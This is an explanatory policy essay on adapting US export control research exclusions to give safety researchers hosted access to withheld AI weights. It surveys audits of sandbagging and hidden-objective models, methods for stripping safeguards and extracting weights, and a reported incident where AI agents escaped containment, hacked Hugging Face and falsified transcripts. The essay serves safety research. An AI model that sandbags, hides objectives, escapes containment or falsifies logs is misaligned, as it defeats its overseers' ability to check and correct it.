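# Export control research exclusions as a template for giving safety researchers access to withheld AI weights

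## Withheld weights and the export control system

US export control law restricts the movement of technical knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague who is in the country on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. But the law does not restrict the results of research that scientists intend to publish. American universities, which teach and employ many foreign citizens, use compliance offices, written plans and locked rooms to apply these two rules.

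AI developers now have a similar problem. A few companies keep the most capable models on their own machines, and outside researchers want to examine them for dangerous flaws, but a copy that gets out can't be recalled. The question is whether developers and universities could adapt the export control arrangements to give researchers access without letting the models leak.

### Weights, and why some developers withhold them

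A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them, called the architecture. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, which store whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to "open-weight" models that anyone can download. Withheld weights are those that a developer keeps on its own or its contractors' machines and does not publish. Companies disagree about how much to withhold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models and NVIDIA,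 Meta and Hugging Face on the side of open ones, although OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025.

Developers have an obvious financial reason to withhold weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival who obtains the file avoids that expense. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that an adversary who stole the weights could erase what may be years of national technological advantage. The reason most relevant to safety is that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so anyone who has the file can remove them with further training. In one experiment collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model for under $200 of computing. That model is old, and developers have since tried to make open weights resistant to tampering,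 but Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on harmful examples can still disable the safeguards.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A hosting site can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have it can keep it, alter it and pass it on. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, but it cannot force a fix onto copies on other people's machines. Theft also puts copies beyond the developer's control, and a thief has less reason for restraint, with no reputation or customers to protect. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct types of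 attack in its summary of a 2024 report that the company's chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND.

Containment means keeping every usable copy of the weights away from anyone not authorized to hold one. Because a loss is permanent, containment has to last as long as the model is worth stealing.

### What outside researchers are asking for

Containment also shuts out researchers who have good reasons to study the weights. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as sending queries to a model and observing the outputs, with no view of its internals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some work in alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) and interpretability (finding out how a model's internals produce its behavior) needs the parameters themselves. Researchers in these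 fields want deep access, meaning the ability to read or change the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result).

Here the two aims collide. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), access of this depth allows the most accurate evaluations and also carries the most serious security risk, since activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model without ever touching the file. The paper's suggested way to lower that risk is to leave the parameters on the developer's servers, or to bring the evaluators to the developer's premises. Both are forms of hosted access, meaning deep access on machines that the developer or another custodian controls, with no copy handed over.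 (Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for something much shallower, such as a chat application.)

Developers moved some way in this direction in the autumn of 2026. In September, Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that existing external access was insufficient for meaningful safety assessments, partly because testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would show the material to outsiders who could report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's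 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organizations whose protocols include a secure on-site environment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The evaluators the two companies named are specialist organizations that assess a company's risks by agreement with the company. None is a university, and an academic group with its own research question has no obvious place in this arrangement.

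### An invented research group

The research group and the model in this example are invented. The group has eight members at a US university: three US citizens, one permanent resident born in Iran, and four people on visas (one British, one Indian and two Chinese). They want to search the withheld model for hidden objectives, which are aims that a model pursues without showing them in its ordinary behavior, and to publish what they find.

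The model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the file is 1 terabyte. It fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

Safety researchers do have a real research aim, which is to find out whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the "alignment audit", a systematic investigation of this question. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a misaligned model and judged auditing techniques by how much they helped to diagnose it. Some techniques don't require access to a model's internals. The one in *Spilling the Beans* trains a model to report its own objectives and needs no access to activations. But it does require permission to train the model, which counts as deep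 access because training changes the weights.

### The export control system in outline

The relevant federal rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The EAR, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the ITAR, run by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, are stricter and cover military items and related technical data. On a campus, the EAR would typically cover know-how about a physics lab's infrared camera, and the ITAR would typically cover a defense contractor's drawings of a missile guidance system lent to the aerospace department.

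The ITAR use the US Munitions List, and the EAR use the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number. Unlisted items under the EAR fall into a residual class, EAR99, and seldom need a license. A lab's infrared camera may well have a classification number, while its desk lamps are EAR99.

A license is the government's permission for a particular transfer. Under the EAR, whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. A university that wants to teach an Indian doctoral student how to overhaul a listed camera must apply if sending the same know-how to India would require a license and no license exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application. The application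 should include a passport, a visa and a résumé with every gap explained, and "for research purposes" is too vague a description of the work. The stated policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorized uses or users and the applicant accepts the license conditions.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company through a private notice called an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points to that power in discussing the probable basis of the June 2026 order that closed two Anthropic models to foreign nationals. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce had lifted the order by the end of the month.

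The student's case depends on the deemed export rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a university that releases controlled source code or technology to a foreign person on US soil has exported it to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" means the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a release is any act that reveals it. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the Stanford accelerator laboratory SLAC, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training as examples, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* adds demonstrations and site visits. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States, which may count as passing it to China. The ITAR have a broader equivalent which, according to Boston College,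 covers every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as well as countries of permanent residency.

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Four of the eight members of the hypothetical group are foreign persons. The member born in Iran is not one of them, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person, regardless of country of birth.

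Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that these rules do not affect most university research in practice. A large part of the reason is the fundamental research exclusion, which removes from the EAR technology and software that arise from research intended for publication. The ITAR have a narrower version. A Chinese doctoral student who measures how a new sensor material responds to heat, for a paper the lab means to publish, can discuss the measurements with anyone. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone provides so that the research can begin, according to a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

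Institutions write a technology control plan for any technology that remains controlled, stating who may access it, where, and under what safeguards and checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for one with every deemed export application. Its *Deemed Export FAQs*, a page from before 2013, lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. For the camera lab, this might mean a badge lock, a list of approved people, an encrypted drive for the manuals, a training session each autumn and a yearly check that the plan has been followed.

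### What "template" means, and five tests

"Template" is used narrowly here to mean a rule that frees some research from licensing, plus an institutional compliance system that handles the rest. Universities need both. Without the exclusion, a lab with foreign students might have to check every result against the control lists before discussing it at a weekly meeting. The lab would also have to refuse controlled equipment and data, or leave them unsecured, if it had no control plans.

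A developer could copy the export control design into a contract, and a future law could adopt it, even if export law does not cover weights. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have extended controls to weights, but Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The Just Security article on model outputs already gives the idea some support. It recommends technology control plans, including logging, screening, training and audits, for AI companies whose foreign employees use unreleased models.

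There are two reasons to doubt that export controls are a good template for access to withheld weights. First, deemed export rules sort people by nationality and immigration status, but a US citizen with a portable drive can breach containment as completely as anyone else. Second, a person who copies a weight file has the whole model, whereas a visitor who sees a controlled drawing learns only part of what they need to build the device.

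An arrangement for withheld weights has to face five tests:

1. Does it reach the weights? The invented group needs to read and perhaps change the model's internals, and a better chat window would not help it.
2. Does it admit the right people? That means those with the skill for the work and an acceptable risk of misusing it, which may or may not match the line between the four foreign persons and the other four.
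3. Does it keep copies contained?
4. Does it leave findings publishable, including those that embarrass the developer?
5. Can anyone detect a breach?

An arrangement can easily pass some of these tests by failing others. Giving the group a copy on a drive provides access but abandons containment. Prompt-only access protects the file but leaves the group unable to do most of what it came to do. A developer's veto over papers might keep a dangerous detail from getting out, but the results would no longer be independent. Detection needs its own test because copying a file leaves the original in place. A lab can see that a camera is missing, but a custodian whose terabyte of weights has been copied may have no sign of it unless it logged the access.

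## Choosing how much access a study needs

A request to work on withheld weights should be at least as specific as a deemed export application, because deep access can mean anything from recording a few activations to taking away a copy of the weights. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. Applying that rule requires some knowledge of what each level of access makes possible and what it puts at risk.

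### A ladder of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts access into black-box, grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (a full view and the ability to retrain the model). Containment also depends on who holds the weights, which those categories don't cover, so the ladder below has five rungs.

| Rung | What a researcher can do | What could leave the building | Work that needs it |
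|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send text and read the replies | Replies, including dangerous ones, and enough of them to train an imitation | Audits of behavior; a first search for hidden objectives |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | Clues to the model's size and design | Measuring rare behavior |
| Activations and gradients on hosted machines | Read and alter the model's intermediate numbers as it runs | Recorded activations, which can reveal parts of the weights | Interpretability; audits for information the model never puts into words |
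| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | Recipes for removing safeguards; altered versions of the model | Deliberately flawed models; bringing out concealed abilities |
| Full copy | Anything, on any machine, indefinitely | The whole model | Work that no custodian will host |

Prompt access can be much wider than a chat window without exposing the model's internals. A developer can offer versions of the model from partway through training, a version that never learned to refuse, the raw written reasoning, or a setting with the safety filters off. It can also allow prefilling, where researchers write the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

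Output probabilities are useful mainly because they let a researcher measure rare replies without collecting thousands of samples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model gives some incriminating reply once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who can only read replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A researcher with access to the probabilities can calculate the reply's likelihood in a single pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but only for a wording they thought to check.

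The probabilities also reveal some details of the model's architecture. In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of, say, 10,000 numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. However many prompts someone sends, the lists of scores can vary in only about 10,000 independent ways, and counting those ways reveals the model's width, which is the length of the internal list. *Expanding External Access* cites work by Carlini and colleagues that extracted architectural details from probabilities. A rival might want these details, but they are far from enough to make a usable copy of the model.

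Activations can reveal much more. A single table of weights in the model that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others holds 100 million weights. Recording its inputs and outputs for 10,000 sufficiently varied tokens gives enough equations to solve for every weight. But the recordings contain 200 million numbers, twice as many as the weights they reveal. Rebuilding a whole model this way would require taking out at least about as much data as the model's file contains, so a custodian can make it impractical by limiting outgoing data.

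Companies already sell a restricted form of hosted fine-tuning, in which customers upload examples and then use the adjusted model through a hosted service. Alignment researchers often want more, such as control over the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training. Even if the weights stay on the custodian's machines, a malicious researcher could remove the model's safeguards and use it for an attack.

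### What deeper access has found

In 2024 the debate over how much access a study needs was largely about principle. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum and noted that it avoids some of the risks of stronger forms of access. Since then, researchers have compared levels of access on models in which they planted flaws, so they know the right answer in advance.

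Deeper access should help because nobody can try every prompt, so the worst behavior found by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes this theoretical argument and also finds that where attacks that alter a model's weights or activations succeed, prompt attacks that the evaluators had held back tend to succeed too. Tampering can therefore warn testers of weaknesses that their own prompts would miss.

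In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors more access partway through the study. Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them distracting quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives. The auditors, called the blue team, were not told which models were sandbagging. They spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The referees then gave them another 80 person-hours and let them train the models, and they classified two correctly.

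Two out of five is still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was more useful, because it restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so it was a poor way to tell the two kinds apart, but a developer that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to do that. The study had only one blue team, and the researchers caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

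Tools that read a model's internals have a more mixed record. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted each of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in four ways, producing 56 models. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised that to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. They used a second model to write many different prompts, prefilled replies or fragments of text for the target to continue.

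Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained hardest against confessing. Part of the problem was that the investigator agent, a fairly small model, sometimes failed to follow up when a tool turned up the right clue. A better investigator might get more out of the same access.

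*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking. The researchers trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Techniques that wrote the start of the model's reply for it, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Tools that examine the model's internals usually beat the baseline but did less well than these techniques.

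In an earlier draft from that project, the internals tools looked unrealistically good on one kind of model because the narrow training data had left traces of the secret in its activations. The researchers fixed this by mixing in unrelated conversations, but similar problems may inflate other results. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that the planted objective ranked first in all six runs across two families of open models. But it used small, narrow add-ons to the models and prompts that were known to bring the objective out, so the result probably overstates how well the method works.

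So far the lowest level of access seems sufficient, though researchers would need a better version of it than the public gets, with prefilling and raw text completion allowed. The best evidence for giving them more comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English using two altered copies of the model under study. V turns an activation h into a short text, and R estimates h from that text alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, which grows when the text leaves out something important.

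Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model exploited known errors in the program that had graded it during training, and hid that it was doing so. An automated auditor with the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. The tool did not help the auditor find significantly more of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but it helped the auditor work out what the habits had in common.

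That may explain why the studies seem to disagree. Most of the behaviors in *AuditBench* show up in replies if the auditor finds the right prompt, so a tool that generates many prompts does well. A motive can influence many harmless-looking replies without appearing in any of them. An audit for hidden objectives is meant to find the motive, so the Anthropic experiment is the closer match, although an auditor who fails at least 85% of the time is not reliable. The tool's explanations also sometimes mention phrases that were never in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than details.

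Prompt-based audits may also get weaker. Much current oversight relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. These findings don't prove that activations will provide the information that written reasoning no longer does, but they do mean that an access policy based on what prompts can reveal today may become outdated.

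### Whether open-weight models would do instead

Nearly all the experiments above ran on open weights, and the largest used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so a developer could reasonably ask why researchers need its withheld model. Anyone can download a capable model, plant a flaw in it and study the internals, without a custodian or any risk to anyone's secrets. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the strongest withheld ones.

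This objection is mostly right for research that develops methods. A developer can share the method for building a new auditing tool even if it can't share its model's weights. Anthropic released the training code for its activation reader, along with trained readers for several open models, so outsiders can already learn how the tool behaves and where it fails. Most work on deliberately flawed models doesn't need withheld weights either, because the researchers introduce the flaw themselves.

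Research on open-weight models, though, lags further behind the frontier than the models themselves do. Cywiński and colleagues chose models that already had published sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into more readable features. Sparse autoencoders take effort to train, so researchers keep returning to the models that have them. *AuditBench* used Llama 3.3 70B, which was 14 months old when the paper appeared.

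It is also unclear how well a result on one model predicts the result on another. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way, and their main results all came from the same base model. If changing the training recipe can make a useful tool harmful, a good score on Llama is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on a withheld model with a different design and perhaps ten times the parameters.

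The tools may need rebuilding too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an activation reader learns the activations of one model, and that training a new reader for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a proposal by Zhao and colleagues for a shared reader with a small adapter for each model. That would cut the cost, but someone would still have to fit the adapter to the withheld model's activations.

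Some facts are specific to one model, so researchers can't learn them by studying a substitute. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Output from Anthropic's activation reader suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. The reader's output also showed signs that Opus 4.6 saw 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark as tests, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

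After an incident in July 2026, investigators had to work without access to the main model involved. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had escaped from their isolated environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts from METR's report that the investigators could not even send prompts to the model, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

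Henry thinks someone should have read the model's internals. That might have helped, but he also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long sequences of autonomous behavior. The incident establishes only that the investigators' questions concerned one unreleased model and that studying Llama could not have answered them.

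A sensible rule would be to require researchers to show that their method finds planted flaws in an open-weight model before they ask for time on the withheld one. The developer would get some evidence that the access was worth granting, and the researchers would make their early mistakes on a model where mistakes matter less.

### What the invented group should ask for

Suppose the eight researchers have met that requirement and now want to search the one-trillion-parameter model for hidden objectives. They would probably start by prompting it. A second model would write the beginnings of several thousand replies, and the researchers would see how the target model continues them. They would also check the output probabilities of replies that would reveal a hidden objective, in case the model can produce them but rarely does. The custodian could provide all of this through an interface.

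Next they would record activations while the model works and train probes on them, which requires hosted access to the internals. Some tools compare a model's activations with those of the model it was trained from, so the group should also ask for the earlier version. *How to train your model organism* (2026) makes this comparison in half of its tests.

Building an activation reader like Anthropic's requires hosted fine-tuning. The part that writes the text would be a full-sized altered copy of the model, adding another terabyte, and the part that rebuilds the activation would add around half a terabyte. Both would contain lightly modified withheld weights, so the custodian would have to protect them from theft as well as the original file. The group could take its findings home, but not the tool it built.

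With fine-tuning access, the group should also plant a hidden objective in a hosted version of the model and check whether its methods find it. Without this check, the group can learn very little from a clean result. Suppose it starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective, and its method would detect one 15% of the time with no false alarms. A single clean audit lowers the 10% to about 8.6%. Repeating the audit helps only if it doesn't keep failing for the same reason. The self-report training in *Spilling the Beans* and the one-answer training that undid sandbagging also belong at this level of access.

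All of these experiments can be done without a copy of the weights, as long as the group can run its own code where the weights are hosted. A fixed list of approved operations would be easier to secure, but a list drawn up in early 2026 would not have included the activation reader that Anthropic published that May. New methods are much of what academic researchers have to contribute. However, custom code is harder to check, so the custodian has to rely more on controlling the outputs.

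The group might still want a copy of the weights so that it could repeat its experiments after the developer retires the model, and run tests without the developer seeing which ones. But the developer could allow repeat experiments by promising to preserve the exact version, and the contract could limit what the developer monitors. A copy also would not prove that the group had studied the same model the public uses, since the developer would choose which file to hand over.

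Researchers may find it harder to get enough time with a model than to get deep access to it. The four-person blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours, or 60 hours each, on five much smaller models, not counting preparation. *Expanding External Access* reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The invented group should ask for months, because it also has to train an activation reader and run its planted-objective test before it can interpret anything it finds.

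## Testing whether the research exclusion covers the work

A university compliance office that received the hypothetical group's request would first ask whether the fundamental research exclusion applies. The exclusion plausibly covers most of what the group would learn, but it doesn't cover the weights.

### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research, and some wanted tighter controls on scientific communication. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982. It found that a substantial amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities and open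 scientific communication. On campuses, the panel was particularly concerned about the know-how that visitors pick up by working on a project for a long time.

The panel wanted most university research to be completely open and a little of it classified. In a small "gray area" between the two, it would accept restrictions only on a technology that met all of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
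- It has direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

If the criteria named another country instead of the Soviet Union, a withheld frontier model might meet all four today, though the last is doubtful for anything an open-weight model can already do. Even for gray areas, the strictest measure the panel recommended was a written agreement, according to the National Academies' full recommendations. The agreement could bar nationals of designated countries from a project and give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the agency could not require them. The panel also advised the government not to use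 the EAR or the ITAR for gray areas in the university research it funds.

President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify them, and it must consider whether to do so before it awards the grant. Unclassified results stay unrestricted, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

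That is a large exception, since export control itself rests on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes academics' relief at the directive but also points to a loophole in it. More important here, the directive covers the "products of fundamental research" and does not entitle researchers to the material they need to begin.

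NSDD-189 still appears to be in force in 2026, and no president seems to have rescinded it. *Science and Security Resources* (2020), a guide from the Association of American Universities, records that Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it as national security adviser in November 2001. The guide also lists a 2010 memo by Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, which committed the Defense Department not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless they were classified or the law required it. Stanford's *National Security Decision Directive 189* includes the directive in the background to university policy.

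The government has instead been adding conditions to its funding. According to AAU, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 bars Defense Department funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities, and the 2026 act extends the funding limits. The Pentagon announced further protections in January 2026 in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The National Science Foundation plans a similar ban on using its funds for work with flagged entities, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) describes a plan to vet research proposals automatically and monitor funded projects continuously. Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with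 Pentagon order* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, and that some have cut ties in response.

These measures don't change the rule about results. But a university can now lose a grant over a collaboration even if anyone may read its findings, so the hypothetical group would have to check its funder's terms as well as the export rules.

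### The wording of § 734.8

The EAR's exclusion grew out of the directive's definition, but it doesn't depend on federal funding. Its present wording dates from 2016. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it had considered the phrase "non-proprietary research" but dropped it after 20 commenters objected, most because they found it vague. The final definition covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons." BIS added mathematics in response to one of its technical advisory committees, which removes one possible objection to covering work on neural networks.

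The exclusion is a single sentence with two conditions. The first is that the technology or software "arises during, or results from," fundamental research. The word "during" covers unfinished work, such as a failed experiment or a half-written program, so a lab doesn't have to wait for the final paper before its foreign members can see the data. Both verbs describe things that the research creates.

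Second, the researchers must intend to publish the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* count research intended for publication as fundamental even if no journal accepts it. The researchers must also be free to publish, although some limited kinds of prepublication review are acceptable. The condition applies to each piece of technology or software separately, so a group that publishes its paper but keeps its program secret meets it only for the paper.

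Two notes to the sentence matter most for withheld weights. Under Note 1, the exclusion does not apply to technology or software subject to the EAR that someone releases to researchers so that they can do the research. If a manufacturer lends the camera lab a controlled manual, the lab can publish every measurement it makes, but the manual stays controlled.

Under Note 2, if a researcher, institution or company chooses to restrict a result or treat it as proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR from then on, provided it is the kind of thing the EAR cover. According to a further note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, results that were under publication restrictions come within the exclusion once those restrictions expire, so the same file can change legal status twice without being edited.

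"Subject to the EAR" means only that the agency has jurisdiction. Most items subject to the EAR can go to most places without a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the distinction between results and inputs to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to special license requirements. BIS explains that a collaboration with a listed organization falls outside those requirements if it remains limited to fundamental research, because its results are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). But if the project also involves exporting an item that is subject to the EAR and doesn't meet the terms of the exclusion, that export may need a license.

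### The ITAR version and published information

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), the ITAR exclusion applies only to research at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. METR, Apollo Research and a company's own laboratory could not use it. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, notes that the EAR exclusion can apply outside universities.

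The ITAR exclusion is also part of a definition of information that is published and generally accessible. The University of South Florida guide therefore warns that unpublished results may not qualify until the responsible government agency approves their release. On that reading, a result on a military sensor could be off limits to a foreign student until a journal publishes it. Eleven commenters told BIS during the 2016 revision that the difference between the two sets of rules on prepublication review would make compliance difficult. The State Department planned a separate proposal on fundamental research, but the two definitions still differ. The invented group would face ITAR's stricter definition only if its model or the data supplied with it counted as military, for example because a defense contractor had trained the model on weapons designs.

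The EAR have a separate rule for published information, which applies regardless of where the information came from. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* (2024) places unclassified technology or software outside the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a website. That plausibly covers open-weight models. Many come with license terms, but BIS said in 2016 that copyright protections do not count as restrictions for this purpose. A lab that practices on a downloaded model is therefore using an input that is outside the EAR, so Note 1 does not apply to it.

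One of the rule's exceptions offers a precedent for weights. A file that is ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool and produce a firearm frame remains subject to the EAR even if it is on the public internet. Regulators decided, in effect, that a file a machine can use to make the part is different from an article explaining how to make it. A weight file can also be used directly, once it is on suitable hardware. A future government that wanted to keep published weights under control could extend this exception to them.

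The definition of "published" in the EAR doesn't settle whether stolen weights posted on a public website are still subject to the regulations. In 2016, a commenter observed that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws dealt with such cases. Whether or not the EAR still applies, containment has already failed by the time the weights are posted.

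### Why withheld weights are an input

The invented group's model existed before the group had its research question. The developer would provide access so that the research could take place, and it has no plan to publish the weights. That is the situation Note 1 describes. If releasing the weights to a Chinese citizen required a license, the two Chinese members would need one however sincerely the group intended to publish its findings. (Whether using the weights on a hosted machine amounts to a release is a separate question.)

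This limit makes sense because the exclusion came from the Corson panel and NSDD-189, which were meant to protect scientists' freedom to report what they had found. If a promise to write a paper also exempted the research inputs, anyone could remove the controls on a missile drawing by proposing to study it.

One of several ways to resist this conclusion is to rely on the rule for published information, which treats some submissions "to researchers conducting fundamental research" as publication. The submission can be a dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", and a weight file might count as any of these. But whoever submits the material must intend it to become publicly available if it is accepted for publication. A developer that plans to withhold its weights therefore can't use this provision, though one preparing an open-weight release might use it to show the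 model to foreign researchers beforehand.

Suppose a university lab trains a language model from scratch and plans to put the weights online. The exclusion covers the weights from the first day of training because they arise during research and the lab intends to publish them. Foreign students can therefore work on them and take copies home.

Now suppose the lab finds near the end of training that the model is good at designing toxins, and decides not to release it. Under Note 2, the weights then become subject to the EAR, and the lab has to find out whether it needs a license to keep sharing them. Students may still have copies they took home earlier. The exclusion works well for weights that nobody needs to contain, but it stops applying when someone decides that containment matters. That's late for a safety researcher, because nobody knows during training what the model will be able to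 do. A university would do better to set its access rules before training than to rely on its intention to publish.

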